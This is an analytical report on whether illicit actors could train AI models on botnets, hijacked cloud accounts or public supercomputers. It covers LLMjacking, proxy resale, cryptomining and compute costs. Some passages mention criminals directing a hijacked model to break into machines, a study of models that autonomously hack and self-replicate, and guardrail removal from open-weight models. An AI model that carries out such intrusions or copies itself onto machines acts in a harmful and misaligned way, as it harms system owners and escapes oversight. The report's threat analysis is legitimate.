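These cases are weaker evidence about stolen AI hardware than they seem. A server that only forwards requests to a model elsewhere doesn't need an accelerator. In both cases the criminals also installed XMRig, a program best known for mining Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be mined on ordinary processors. PoeLLM's operator could therefore make money from thousands of servers that would be almost useless for training. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 3,400 had accelerators.

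### Using and reselling other people's AI models

In LLMjacking, a criminal uses someone else's paid or self-hosted AI model without permission. The usual target is a company's account with a cloud provider. The criminal sends requests to models through the account, the provider's computers process them, and the provider bills the company.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases that Google's security business Mandiant investigated. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that thieves in another case made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Several victims had never used their provider's AI services until the thieves switched them on. Shivam (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found an even faster burst of nearly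 200,000 requests in two minutes.

Some thieves use hijacked AI models for their own attacks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service in 2026 and caught criminals trying to use it to plan and carry out break-ins. They instructed the model to install cryptocurrency miners on the machines it broke into, so the same gang would have profited from stealing both AI access and computing power for mining.

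Others sell access. Google found that some groups specialise in breaking into accounts, while others run "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and resell it. One mixer charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs. The sellers probably earned much less than that, because $1 million in revenue would have required nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions. But they had no hardware to run or electricity to pay for. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to prioritise LLMjacking over cryptojacking in future.

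LLMjacking is the theft of inference. The thief receives answers from the model, but the model's parameters stay on the provider's computers. Inference is easy to steal in small pieces because each request is separate. A thief can spread requests over many accounts and, after losing one, still use the answers it already provided.

### Relaying traffic for firms that collect AI training data

Botnets do contribute to AI training in one way, by helping companies collect data. Developers need huge amounts of text, and much of it comes from firms that scrape web pages, meaning they copy them in bulk. Many websites try to block scrapers. Botnets make this harder by supplying residential proxies, which route scrapers' requests through home internet connections. A site that blocks those connections risks blocking real visitors.

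In October 2025, Krebs on Security reported that the operators of the Aisuru botnet had changed their software to make infected devices easier to rent to proxy companies. Experts told the site that the resulting glut of proxies was supporting large-scale data collection for AI projects. The most specific evidence came from Benjamin Brundage, the founder of Synthient, who found that the addresses of a proxy seller advertising cheap bandwidth to scraping companies matched those he had already traced to Aisuru.

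That is good evidence that sellers offered hijacked devices to scraping companies. It doesn't identify the AI developers who ended up with the data, and they may not have known how their suppliers got it. The share of AI scraping that runs through botnets is also unknown. Spur, a company that tracks proxies, counted 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days, but one device can use many addresses. Some of the devices belong to people who agreed, at least formally, to share their connection. Two of the largest proxy companies, Bright Data and Oxylabs, dispute Spur's estimates of their networks and say they operate lawfully.

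A botnet of TV boxes is far better suited to collecting training data than to training a model. If each of Kimwolf's two million devices relayed 100 megabytes a day (less than three minutes of high-definition video), the botnet would relay 200 terabytes a day. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 terabytes of plain text at roughly four bytes per token. Even if the original web pages were 50 times larger than the text in them, the botnet could relay them all in a little over a day. Training Covenant-72B on the same devices would take about nine months, even if they could exchange data instantly.

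### A botnet advertised for AI work

In July 2026, Assaf Morag of the security company Flare described an underground forum advertisement for a botnet system called Mycelium, the first offer of its kind that Flare had seen (Morag, 2026, *Mycelium Framework*). The seller says the system sorts infected machines by what they can provide, such as a graphics card, a local AI model or a stolen key to a paid one, and assigns each machine suitable work. For example, a machine with access to a leading commercial model might write messages to company executives, while one with a small local model produces spam.

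The seller provided no code and no proof that the system worked. Flare found no other trace of it in underground sources, so as of July 2026 nobody was publicly known to have seen Mycelium run. Morag thinks parts of the advertisement may be exaggerated or invented, but considers the basic design feasible because criminals have used most of its components separately. In 2026, academic researchers demonstrated self-spreading software that can run open-weight AI models on the computers it infects.

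Mycelium, as advertised, is a system for inference, password cracking and scanning, not for training. A controller can divide each of these jobs into separate tasks and, if a machine disappears, give its task to another. The advertisement is some evidence that criminals see a market for AI work on hijacked machines, but it doesn't suggest that they have found a way to train a large model on them.

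### The claim about the "7777" botnet

In June 2026 the website WebProNews, citing The Register, claimed that Chinese hackers were training AI models on a botnet called "7777". If true, this would be the first known case.

*Chinese agents caught rebuilding botnets and stirring the pot* (Lyons, 2026), an article in The Register, doesn't support the claim. It covers two separate reports released on the same day. One, from Lumen, is about JDY, the small botnet of routers and similar devices that searches for vulnerable equipment. The other, from OpenAI, is about ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and that probably belonged to people in China. Some of these people had used ChatGPT to write posts and make images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States, which they then posted on X, probably from fake accounts.

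The mistake may have come from the article's headline, which mentions Chinese agents, botnets and AI data centres together. But neither story involves training a model, and the people behind the posts were using an American company's finished model.

Lumen's own report rules out a misunderstanding by The Register. Black Lotus Labs describes JDY's software as a scanner that receives a list of targets, checks which services they run, and sends the results to a central server. The software has a low to moderate effect on an infected device's performance. The number 7777 appears in the report only in a sample of the rules the scanner uses to recognise a particular kind of Oracle server.

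The 7777 botnet is real, but it is a different network. MITRE ATT&CK's *Quad7 Activity* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking operations, describes it as a collection of home and small-office routers. Hackers linked to China have used it to guess passwords at government agencies, law firms and other organisations. The catalogue dates its last observed activity to August 2025, ten months before WebProNews published its story.

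Routers would also be a strange choice for training, since 100,000 of them would probably have no more peak computing power than three H100s. Someone could run a tiny experiment on such a network, but these sources contain no evidence that anyone has. Unless better evidence appears, the WebProNews claim is best treated as an error.

### What the computing power is worth

The economics help to explain why criminals choose other work. Cruz's figure of about $50 an hour for eight B200 accelerators is a useful guide to the current price of computing power. A B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so the price comes to about $2.80 an hour for the power of one H100. Kimwolf's two million devices have the peak rate of about 60 H100s, so their computing power would be worth

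60 × 24 hours × $2.80 ≈ $4,000 a day.

That is at most a fifth of a cent per device, because nobody would pay H100 prices for computing power spread across two million TV boxes with very little memory.

Selling the devices' internet connections brings in much more than selling their computing power. Maskify, a company heavily involved in selling Kimwolf's proxies, charged 30 cents per gigabyte, according to TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics*. At that price, a device that relays about 7 megabytes earns a fifth of a cent, as much as its computing power is worth in a day. Relaying that much takes one second at a typical home upload speed. If each device relayed 100 megabytes a day, customers would pay $60,000 a day, 15 times the value of the computing power.

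The operators' true income is uncertain, because they would have received only part of the 30 cents that customers paid, and many devices would have been offline or without customers at any given time. But even a tenth of that $60,000 would be more than the computing power is worth.

Gaming PCs are a harder test of this argument because their graphics cards are worth far more than the chip in a TV box. An RTX 3060 has about a fortieth of the peak rate of an H100, so four hours of its time a day would be worth 28 cents, or $28,000 a day across the hypothetical botnet of 100,000 PCs. However, each PC could earn the same amount in about two minutes by relaying just under a gigabyte of traffic. Training would compete with the proxy business for the PC's internet connection, its most valuable resource, because it would exchange data with other machines almost constantly. But proxy companies can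 sell only so much traffic, and an operator with spare graphics cards might look for another use for them.

There seems to be no good public estimate of what PoeLLM or similar botnets earn from mining. But mining has the same advantages as selling proxies. The operator is paid from the first day and can add or lose machines without affecting the rest. Someone training a model earns nothing until the model is good enough to use or sell, and the authorities may disrupt the botnet before then.

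The finished model might not be worth much either. Training with 10^23 FLOP, the lowest of the three levels, takes about 83,000 hours on an H100 running at a third of its peak, which costs about $230,000 at a rental price of $2.80 an hour. A successful criminal gang could afford that, although renting leaves a record of the customer. Many models at this level are already free to download, so a criminal who only wanted a capable model would have no reason to train one. Training makes sense mainly for someone who needs a model that nobody else offers, or who cares more about secrecy than money.

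### Hijacked AI servers

Stealing accelerators would change these calculations. A server with eight H100s rents for about $540 a day, and eight such servers have slightly more computing power than all of Kimwolf. These servers also avoid the two worst problems of home computers, limited memory and slow connections. Each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one server can hold the numbers needed to train a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. A thief could therefore train a fairly large model without splitting it between servers. Data centres also tend to have much faster connections than homes.

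The table shows how many of these servers a thief would need for a 90-day run, assuming they work at a third of their peak rate and lose no time to communication. The last column gives the rental value of the computing power.

| Training compute | Example | Servers needed | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | lowest level | 5 | $230,000 |
| 3.3×10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | 160 | $7.7 million |
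| 2.1×10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (estimate) | 1,000 | $49 million |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 (estimate) | 24,000 | $1.2 billion |

Five servers is a small number. It would rise to about nine if the thief lost as much computing power as the eight-copy experiments and INTELLECT-1's run across three continents did. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 such servers, so the method is known to work. This is the strongest reason to take illicit training by criminals seriously.

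Higher levels are much harder to reach. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of about 17 servers, and those servers would need very fast links between them. A thief would have to take over large parts of a single cluster, or choose a smaller model and train it on more text. Matching GPT-4 would take a thousand servers, and few companies own that many.

Criminals have already taken over AI clusters. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes an attack on computers that run Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. The attackers turned powerful clusters into a botnet that spread by itself. According to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*, some of those clusters had Nvidia accelerators, and the attackers used them to mine cryptocurrency. An earlier wave of the same attack lasted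 from September 2023 to March 2024, longer than the 90 days in the table, though individual victims may have recovered much sooner.

These attackers had a better chance to train a model than any operator of a router botnet, because they had accelerators and the clusters already ran software that many developers use for training. They chose mining instead, which suggests that a lack of suitable hardware isn't the only thing stopping criminals from training models. They may also lack the expertise or prefer quick money.

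In the closest known case to illicit training, an intruder broke into a company's Amazon cloud account and gained full control in under ten minutes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* dates the attack to 28 November 2025. The security company Sysdig, which investigated, reported that the intruder first used the victim's access to AI models and then "launched GPU instances for model training". An instance is a server rented from a cloud provider.

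Other accounts suggest the same break-in was much less successful. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026), the intruder tried and failed to start a P5, a type of server built around H100s, under the name "stevan-gpu-monster". The intruder did start one p4d.24xlarge, an older type with eight A100s. Techzine reports that its setup script pointed to a code repository that didn't exist, which suggested to the researchers that an AI model had written the script.

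The script also installed PyTorch, a standard program for building AI models, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*. PyTorch can run finished models as well as train new ones, so installing it doesn't show what the intruder planned. Sysdig may be right about the aim, but none of these accounts describes a training run.

One server of this type could not have trained an advanced model, because it would need almost four years to reach 10^23 FLOP. At the $32.77 an hour that eSecurity Planet gives, the victim's bill would be about $1.1 million. A thief could finish sooner by starting more servers, but the total would stay about the same and the charges would build up faster.

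A bill of that size is close to the largest losses that Google found in its LLMjacking cases, so criminals have already stolen AI services worth about as much as a small training run. They stole the output of finished models, which they could start reselling immediately. A thief who wants to train a model must keep control of a group of servers for weeks, while someone else pays for them and probably wants to use them.

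Muncaster reports that Google also lists renting graphics hardware through victims' accounts among the aims of LLMjacking, so some thieves are already interested in accelerators themselves. They would most likely use them for mining and running open-weight models, but a thief with even one eight-accelerator server could also fine-tune an existing model, which takes far less computing than training a new one.

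## Are jobs smaller than full training more plausible?

A botnet operator who can't train a large model from scratch might still manage a smaller AI job. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, is the first stage. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The table compares the four jobs by how much compute they take and how much data the machines must exchange. For a botnet, the data exchange usually matters more than the compute.

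| Job | Example | Compute (FLOP) | What the machines exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 | updates to the whole model, throughout the run |
| Reinforcement learning | INTELLECT-2, 32 billion parameters | about 2×10^22 (rough estimate) | new versions of the model one way, finished answers the other |
| Fine-tuning | 8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 4.8×10^18 | nothing, if one machine is enough |
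| Inference | a 1,000-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.6×10^13 | a question and an answer |

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning follows the same rule as pre-training, six FLOP per parameter per token, but uses far less text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels, it takes

6 × (8×10^9) × (10^8) = 4.8×10^18 FLOP.

One H100 running at 40% of its peak would finish in about 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 16 bytes per parameter, the job needs 128 gigabytes of memory, but an H100 has only 80. Developers can add a second accelerator, or leave the original parameters fixed and train a small set of new ones.

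*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $27 an hour for 16 H100s from two cloud companies, with a one-hour minimum. At about $1.70 per H100 per hour, the computing for this job would cost about $6.

Spreading the job over a botnet would make it slower. Even if every PC could hold the model, a single exchange of gradients over a 60-megabit home connection would take 2.4 hours, which is more than half the time one H100 needs for the entire job. An operator would do better to use one machine. A single RTX 3060 could finish in about a week if memory-saving methods could fit the model on the card, but anyone can buy a gaming PC, so there would be little need to hijack one.

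### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered machines

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a program scores the answers, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Training then makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers usually takes most of the work. Memory speed is the main limit on generation, while training needs fast arithmetic (*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, 2026), so developers can give the two tasks to separate machines.

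The machines that generate answers don't need to communicate with each other. Each downloads a copy of the model and sends back text, which is far smaller than the model. These machines also need much less memory than training machines, because they store no gradients or optimiser averages.

The copy can be slightly out of date, since an older version of the model can still find a good answer to learn from. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned as well from copies up to four steps old as from current ones.

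### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, starting from the open-weight model QwQ-32B. In each round, contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 maths and coding problems. A central cluster used the answers to update the model, then sent out the new version. The 62-gigabyte file took an average of 14 minutes to reach everyone, but training continued in the meantime because contributors worked from a version two steps old.

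More than 800 nodes took part, according to Epoch AI, and they used about four times as much compute as the central cluster. This was partly because the network discarded any problem on which all 16 answers got the same score, since the model learns by comparing better answers with worse ones. Contributors therefore had to keep generating answers until they had enough useful ones.

The total compute was fairly small. If answers averaged 6,000 tokens, the middle of the range the researchers requested, each round took about 2.6×10^19 FLOP. Two weeks of half-hour rounds would take just under 2×10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the lowest of the three levels of training compute.

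The gains were small too. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a maths competition, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B. The score on a coding test rose from 66.1% to 67.8%, while the score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The model also didn't learn to keep its answers to a requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues note that QwQ-32B had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, which left little room to improve. The run is good evidence that the method works over the internet, but weak evidence of how much the method can improve a model. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

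### Reinforcement learning on home computers

Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports a much clearer improvement. In 2026, Pluralis used 14 Macs in four countries, on ordinary internet connections, to generate answers for a model with 8.3 billion parameters. One B200 accelerator did the training. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate on questions it hadn't seen rose from 29% to 63%.

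Sending only the parameters that change makes it much faster to distribute new versions of the model. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the parameters only slightly, and most of the changes disappear when the trainer rounds the parameters to the lower precision used for generating answers. Ruan and colleagues found that only 1–3% of the rounded parameters changed per step. By sending only those, they made each transfer 79 times smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model. The typical update in Miahi's run was 82 megabytes, which takes about seven seconds to download at 100 megabits per second, which Miahi gives as the global median speed. INTELLECT-2's full 62-gigabyte file would take 83 minutes at that speed.

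Companies already use this kind of training across distant sites. Ruan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters that the software company Cursor trained on accelerators in three regions because no single region could run the whole job.

Bad results are also easier to catch than in pre-training. INTELLECT-2's validators could check whether a contributor had used the right model, and this check was up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. A botnet operator could use a similar check to detect tampering with the hijacked machines.

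Most botnets would still have too little memory per machine. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* gives a machine with four 24-gigabyte RTX 3090s as an example of sufficient hardware for a 32-billion-parameter model. Miahi's smaller model took up about 9 gigabytes, so it would just fit on the 12-gigabyte cards in the hypothetical botnet of gaming PCs, but not on a TV box.

The operator would also need accelerators for the training part of the job. Miahi stopped at 14 Macs because one B200 couldn't use the output of any more. Jaghouar and colleagues found that generation took 4.5 times as much compute as training. At that ratio, hijacked machines can multiply the operator's own computing power by at most 5.5. Using the full output of 100,000 gaming PCs would take up to 90 H100s at the centre, and an operator with that many H100s would have less need of a botnet. This limit may loosen, though. Jaghouar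 and colleagues expect generation to take a growing share of the compute as models practise on harder problems, because fewer of the answers will be worth learning from.

### Inference

Inference is the easiest job to spread over many machines, and some of those machines can be used without a break-in. Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 computers that anyone on the internet could reach and that were running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models (The Hacker News, 2026). Many were on home or office connections.

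Far fewer of the machines were dependable. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity, while 36% of the computers appeared only once. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and 72% of the models' storage formats used 4 bits per number. A 4-bit model takes up half a byte of memory per parameter. Ordinary training requires 32 times as much, so a computer that runs such a model comfortably may have far too little memory to train it.

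### Rent or hijack?

These comparisons suggest that jobs small enough for a botnet can often be run cheaply on rented computers, and that a botnet couldn't handle jobs so large that renting computers for them would attract notice.

The fine-tuning example costs about $6. Miahi's run used its B200 for about 17 hours, which would cost a little over $100 at the price Cruz gives. Savings this small hardly justify the trouble of running a botnet.

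At the other extreme, reaching DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 90 days would take 160 servers with eight H100s each. Renting that many requires dealing closely with a supplier. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a whole cluster to buying drugs, even for lawful customers. But a botnet of home computers is no substitute, because its network links are slow and its machines have little memory.

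A training run of 10^23 FLOP falls in between. At $1.70 per H100-hour, it costs about $140,000, which a successful gang could afford, but no network of mainly consumer graphics cards has yet completed a run that large.

The dilemma is weaker for someone who can't rent at all, perhaps because of sanctions or because a payment record would be too dangerous. But they can buy old hardware for small jobs. Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that ten second-hand Nvidia V100s cost only a few thousand dollars and that American export controls don't cover them. Together they have about the same peak speed as one H100, so they could do the fine-tuning example in an afternoon if the job divided well between them. A botnet would help only if the person needed much more computing power, and they would then face all the difficulties of training on home computers.

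Hijacked accelerator servers are a more serious exception. As few as five could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in about 90 days, and one is more than enough for fine-tuning or for the central part of a reinforcement-learning run. A criminal with a stolen cloud account is in a similar position, since the rental record leads to the victim. The dilemma therefore applies much more to botnets of household devices than to theft of computing power in general.

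### Does harm require a new model?

Someone who wants to use AI to do harm may not need to train a model. Puri, a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, studied how much computing power harmful uses of small models require. Puri collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen steeply. At one score level, it fell to about a tenth in a year.

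Puri then broke down real cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into the text, images and audio each would require. Measurements on a V100 showed how much compute each piece took, and simulations varied uncertain quantities such as the length of a message. Ten V100s were enough for even the highest estimates. One typical academic experiment in biomedicine used more compute than any of the campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop ordinary science.

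The study measured the cost of producing the material but didn't test whether it would fool anyone. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, and acknowledged that this isn't fully proven. Test scores can also make small models look more useful than they are. Still, even if the costs were ten times higher than estimated, most of these campaigns would be affordable without a botnet.

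Much stronger models are also free to download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

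Users can also remove the guardrails from open-weight models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. But the largest models are too big for household devices. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100s even at 4 bits per parameter.

### The case that frontier training still matters most

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in models from the developers who spend most on compute. Better chips and methods make a given level of performance cheaper over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements also let the biggest spenders train better models, so they stay ahead while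 older abilities spread. On this view, governments should watch the largest developers most closely and use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences.

Some recent evidence supports the idea that smaller jobs are more plausible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into vulnerable computers and copy an AI model onto them. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in overall cyber ability, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind.

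Pilz and colleagues recognise exceptions. Some specialised models in biology could be dangerous without needing much compute, and in some fields attackers may have an advantage even over defenders with better models. Puri adds that a campaign doesn't have to be large to matter. The study's disinformation campaign, modelled on the Brexit referendum, involved only 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

Both views can be right, because they concern different harms. Fraud and disinformation need only models that are already available, while the newest abilities come from training runs far too large for any botnet. In either case, a criminal has little reason to train a model from scratch. A thief who spent 90 days training on five stolen servers could expect a model like Covenant-72B, which roughly matched a model from 2023. By waiting four months instead, the thief could probably get a free model about as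 good as the best closed ones available at the start.

This comparison depends on companies continuing to publish their strong models. Miahi notes that China, the source of many of them, is considering restrictions on its most sought-after models. People could keep using the models they have already downloaded, but if new releases stopped, those models would fall further behind each year and illicit training would become more attractive.

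## Could a government train an advanced model on computers it already has?

Governments own computers that avoid the two worst problems of a botnet. A large public supercomputer has thousands of accelerators with plenty of memory, and its internal links are thousands of times faster than a home connection. The most powerful public supercomputer in the US could match GPT-4's training compute in under three weeks, but matching Grok 4's would take more than a year. Other users also already need the machine for their own work.

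### Public supercomputers

TOP500 (2026) ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on the LINPACK equation-solving test. In June 2026, five machines exceeded 10^18 FLOP per second. LineShine in Shenzhen, China, ranked first. Three others belong to the US Department of Energy: El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The fifth machine is JUPITER in Germany. The top ten had not changed by the November edition.

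LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, so the ranking is a poor guide to AI training. The table gives each machine's accelerators in H100-equivalents, based on their peak 16-bit speeds. The last column shows how long the whole machine would take to perform 10^26 FLOP at 30% of its peak speed. 10^26 FLOP is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4 and a fifth of that used to train Grok 4.

| Machine | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
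|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 44,500 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 3 months |
| Aurora (US) | 63,700 Intel Max | 32,000 | 4 months |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 23,500 Nvidia GH200 | 23,000 | 5 months |
| Frontier (US) | 38,000 AMD MI250X | 15,000 | 9 months |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,800 Nvidia GH200 | 11,000 | 1 year |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,400 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | 2 years |

The figure for Aurora is the least certain. Aurora's rated 64-bit speed suggests that its chips run well below their top speed, so the figure is based on an assumed 5×10^14 FLOP per second for each accelerator, about 60% of Intel's stated maximum.

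LineShine isn't in the table because it has no accelerators. It uses about 45,000 conventional processors with 304 cores each. It is more than 20% faster than El Capitan on LINPACK, but on a related test that allows lower precision, LineShine reached 7.92×10^18 FLOP per second while El Capitan reached 16.7×10^18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The table's estimate for El Capitan assumes that training runs at about four-fifths of its speed on the lower-precision test. At the same fraction, LineShine would take about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP. This estimate is probably optimistic, since most software for training large models is written for accelerators.

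It is hard to say what else China has, because owners choose whether to submit their machines to the TOP500 ranking. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several machines of this class but no longer took part. LineShine appeared seven months later, and the November 2026 list included no other big Chinese system. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems on that list and 163 American ones, but these figures are a poor measure of how much computing power the Chinese state controls.

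### New government machines for AI

Some governments are now buying computers designed mainly for AI. The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora, describes it in *Genesis Mission* as a national initiative to use AI in science, energy and national security.

Its first new supercomputer, Lux, is at Oak Ridge. On 20 November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operates Lux, says it has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators, each with its own 400-gigabit-per-second link.

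Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, so it would need about 13 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. It has a peak of 20×10^18 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, while AMD's figures for El Capitan's chips add up to about 87×10^18. SiliconANGLE reports that Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, expected Lux to have three times El Capitan's AI performance, but these specifications don't support that.

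Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission. AMD, which helped to pay for the machine, uses some of the rest for testing, and outside organisations can buy time too. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, where a node-hour is one server with eight accelerators working for an hour. At 30% of peak, this would supply

175,000 × 8 × 3,600 seconds × (2.5×10^15) × 0.3 ≈ 3.8×10^24 FLOP,

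slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's training compute. A government agency that wanted a model of that size could therefore get the computing power from a fairly small share of one public machine.

Two much larger systems, Equinox and Solstice, are due at Argonne. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Equinox is planned to have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, with delivery in 2026, and Solstice 100,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as a 200-megawatt second phase of the project. If its chips match the B200, Solstice will have the computing power of about 225,000 H100s, or 60% of that of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, and could perform 10^26 FLOP in 17 days.

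Neither Equinox nor Solstice appears to be ready. In May 2026 gentic.news reported that engineers were setting up Equinox and that Solstice would now use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Undated pages from Argonne National Laboratory describe an earlier stage. ALCF calls both systems "still in early stages of development", and *Next-Generation AI Systems* says they are being planned.

Announcements can make such machines sound more powerful than they are. Tom's Hardware gives the two Argonne systems a combined 2,200×10^18 FLOP per second, or 2×10^16 per accelerator. That is nearly nine times the 16-bit rate of a B200, so the figure must be for a lower-precision format.

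More machines are planned or newly open. Oak Ridge expects one, Discovery, in 2028, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes plans for two Vera Rubin systems, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos. Horizon, a publicly funded machine at the University of Texas, admitted its first users in November 2026, according to Yarbrough's *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (2026).

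### Intelligence data centres

Intelligence agencies also have large data centres, but they rarely disclose what equipment is inside. The best-known is the US National Security Agency's site in Bluffdale, Utah, which opened in the mid-2010s with a power supply of about 65 megawatts. Press accounts at the time described it as a facility for storing intercepted communications. Storing and searching data takes many disks and ordinary processors, which are of little use for training a large model.

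The Utah site's building and power supply might be more useful than its original computers. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that 70–90% of a data centre's electricity goes to its computing hardware, and most of the rest to cooling. An eight-H100 server needs about 10 kilowatts, so the site could power between 36,000 and 46,000 H100s if the agency removed all its other computing hardware. That would make it close to El Capitan in scale.

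The agency would still have to buy the accelerators, for over a billion dollars at an assumed $30,000 each, and would probably have to replace much of the cooling and networking. Pilz and Heim also caution that only a small fraction of large data centres host supercomputers, and that an AI cluster is hard to distinguish from a general-purpose one without knowing its hardware. A secret cluster might therefore already exist at such a site, but the building's size and electricity use cannot prove it.

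### How long El Capitan would take

El Capitan is a good test case because it has more usable AI computing power than any other public machine in the table. With 44,500 accelerators at about 10^15 FLOP per second each, and 30% effective use, it would sustain

44,500 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.3×10^19 FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 87 days, or nearly three months.

The first two inputs, the number of accelerators and the peak speed of each, are fairly solid. Lawrence Livermore reports 44,544 accelerators. TOP500 lists 11,340,000 cores, which implies 45,000 accelerators at 252 cores per MI300A. AMD gives the chip's peak 16-bit rate as 9.8×10^14 FLOP per second, only 2% below the round figure of 10^15.

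The 30% is harder to check, because nobody has published a training run that used the whole machine. El Capitan's score of 16.7×10^18 on the lower-precision test is about 38% of its peak, but that test isn't AI training. Training experiments on Frontier, which has older AMD chips, are a closer comparison. In 2023, a team from Oak Ridge briefly trained a trillion-parameter model on part of Frontier and reached 32% of peak. The following year, a team led by the University of Maryland used about 16,400 of Frontier's accelerators, a little over two-fifths of the machine, and reached only about 22%. At 22%, training on El Capitan would take almost four months.

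Hardware failures would add some time. The French supercomputer Jean Zay lost one or two accelerators a week while training a model on 384 of them. At the same failure rate, El Capitan would lose about one an hour. This is a far smaller problem than in a botnet that loses a machine every few seconds, and engineers can deal with it by saving the model often and keeping spare servers ready. But the run would need skilled staff on hand day and night.

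A leading AI company could do the same training much faster. Fairwater Atlanta has eight times El Capitan's computing power and would finish in about 10 days under the same assumptions. The computers at New Carlisle can draw 35 times as much electricity as El Capitan, which draws about 30 megawatts. El Capitan would need about 14 months to train a model with as much compute as was used to train Grok 4, and by then the leading models would probably be well ahead.

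### Models that public machines have trained

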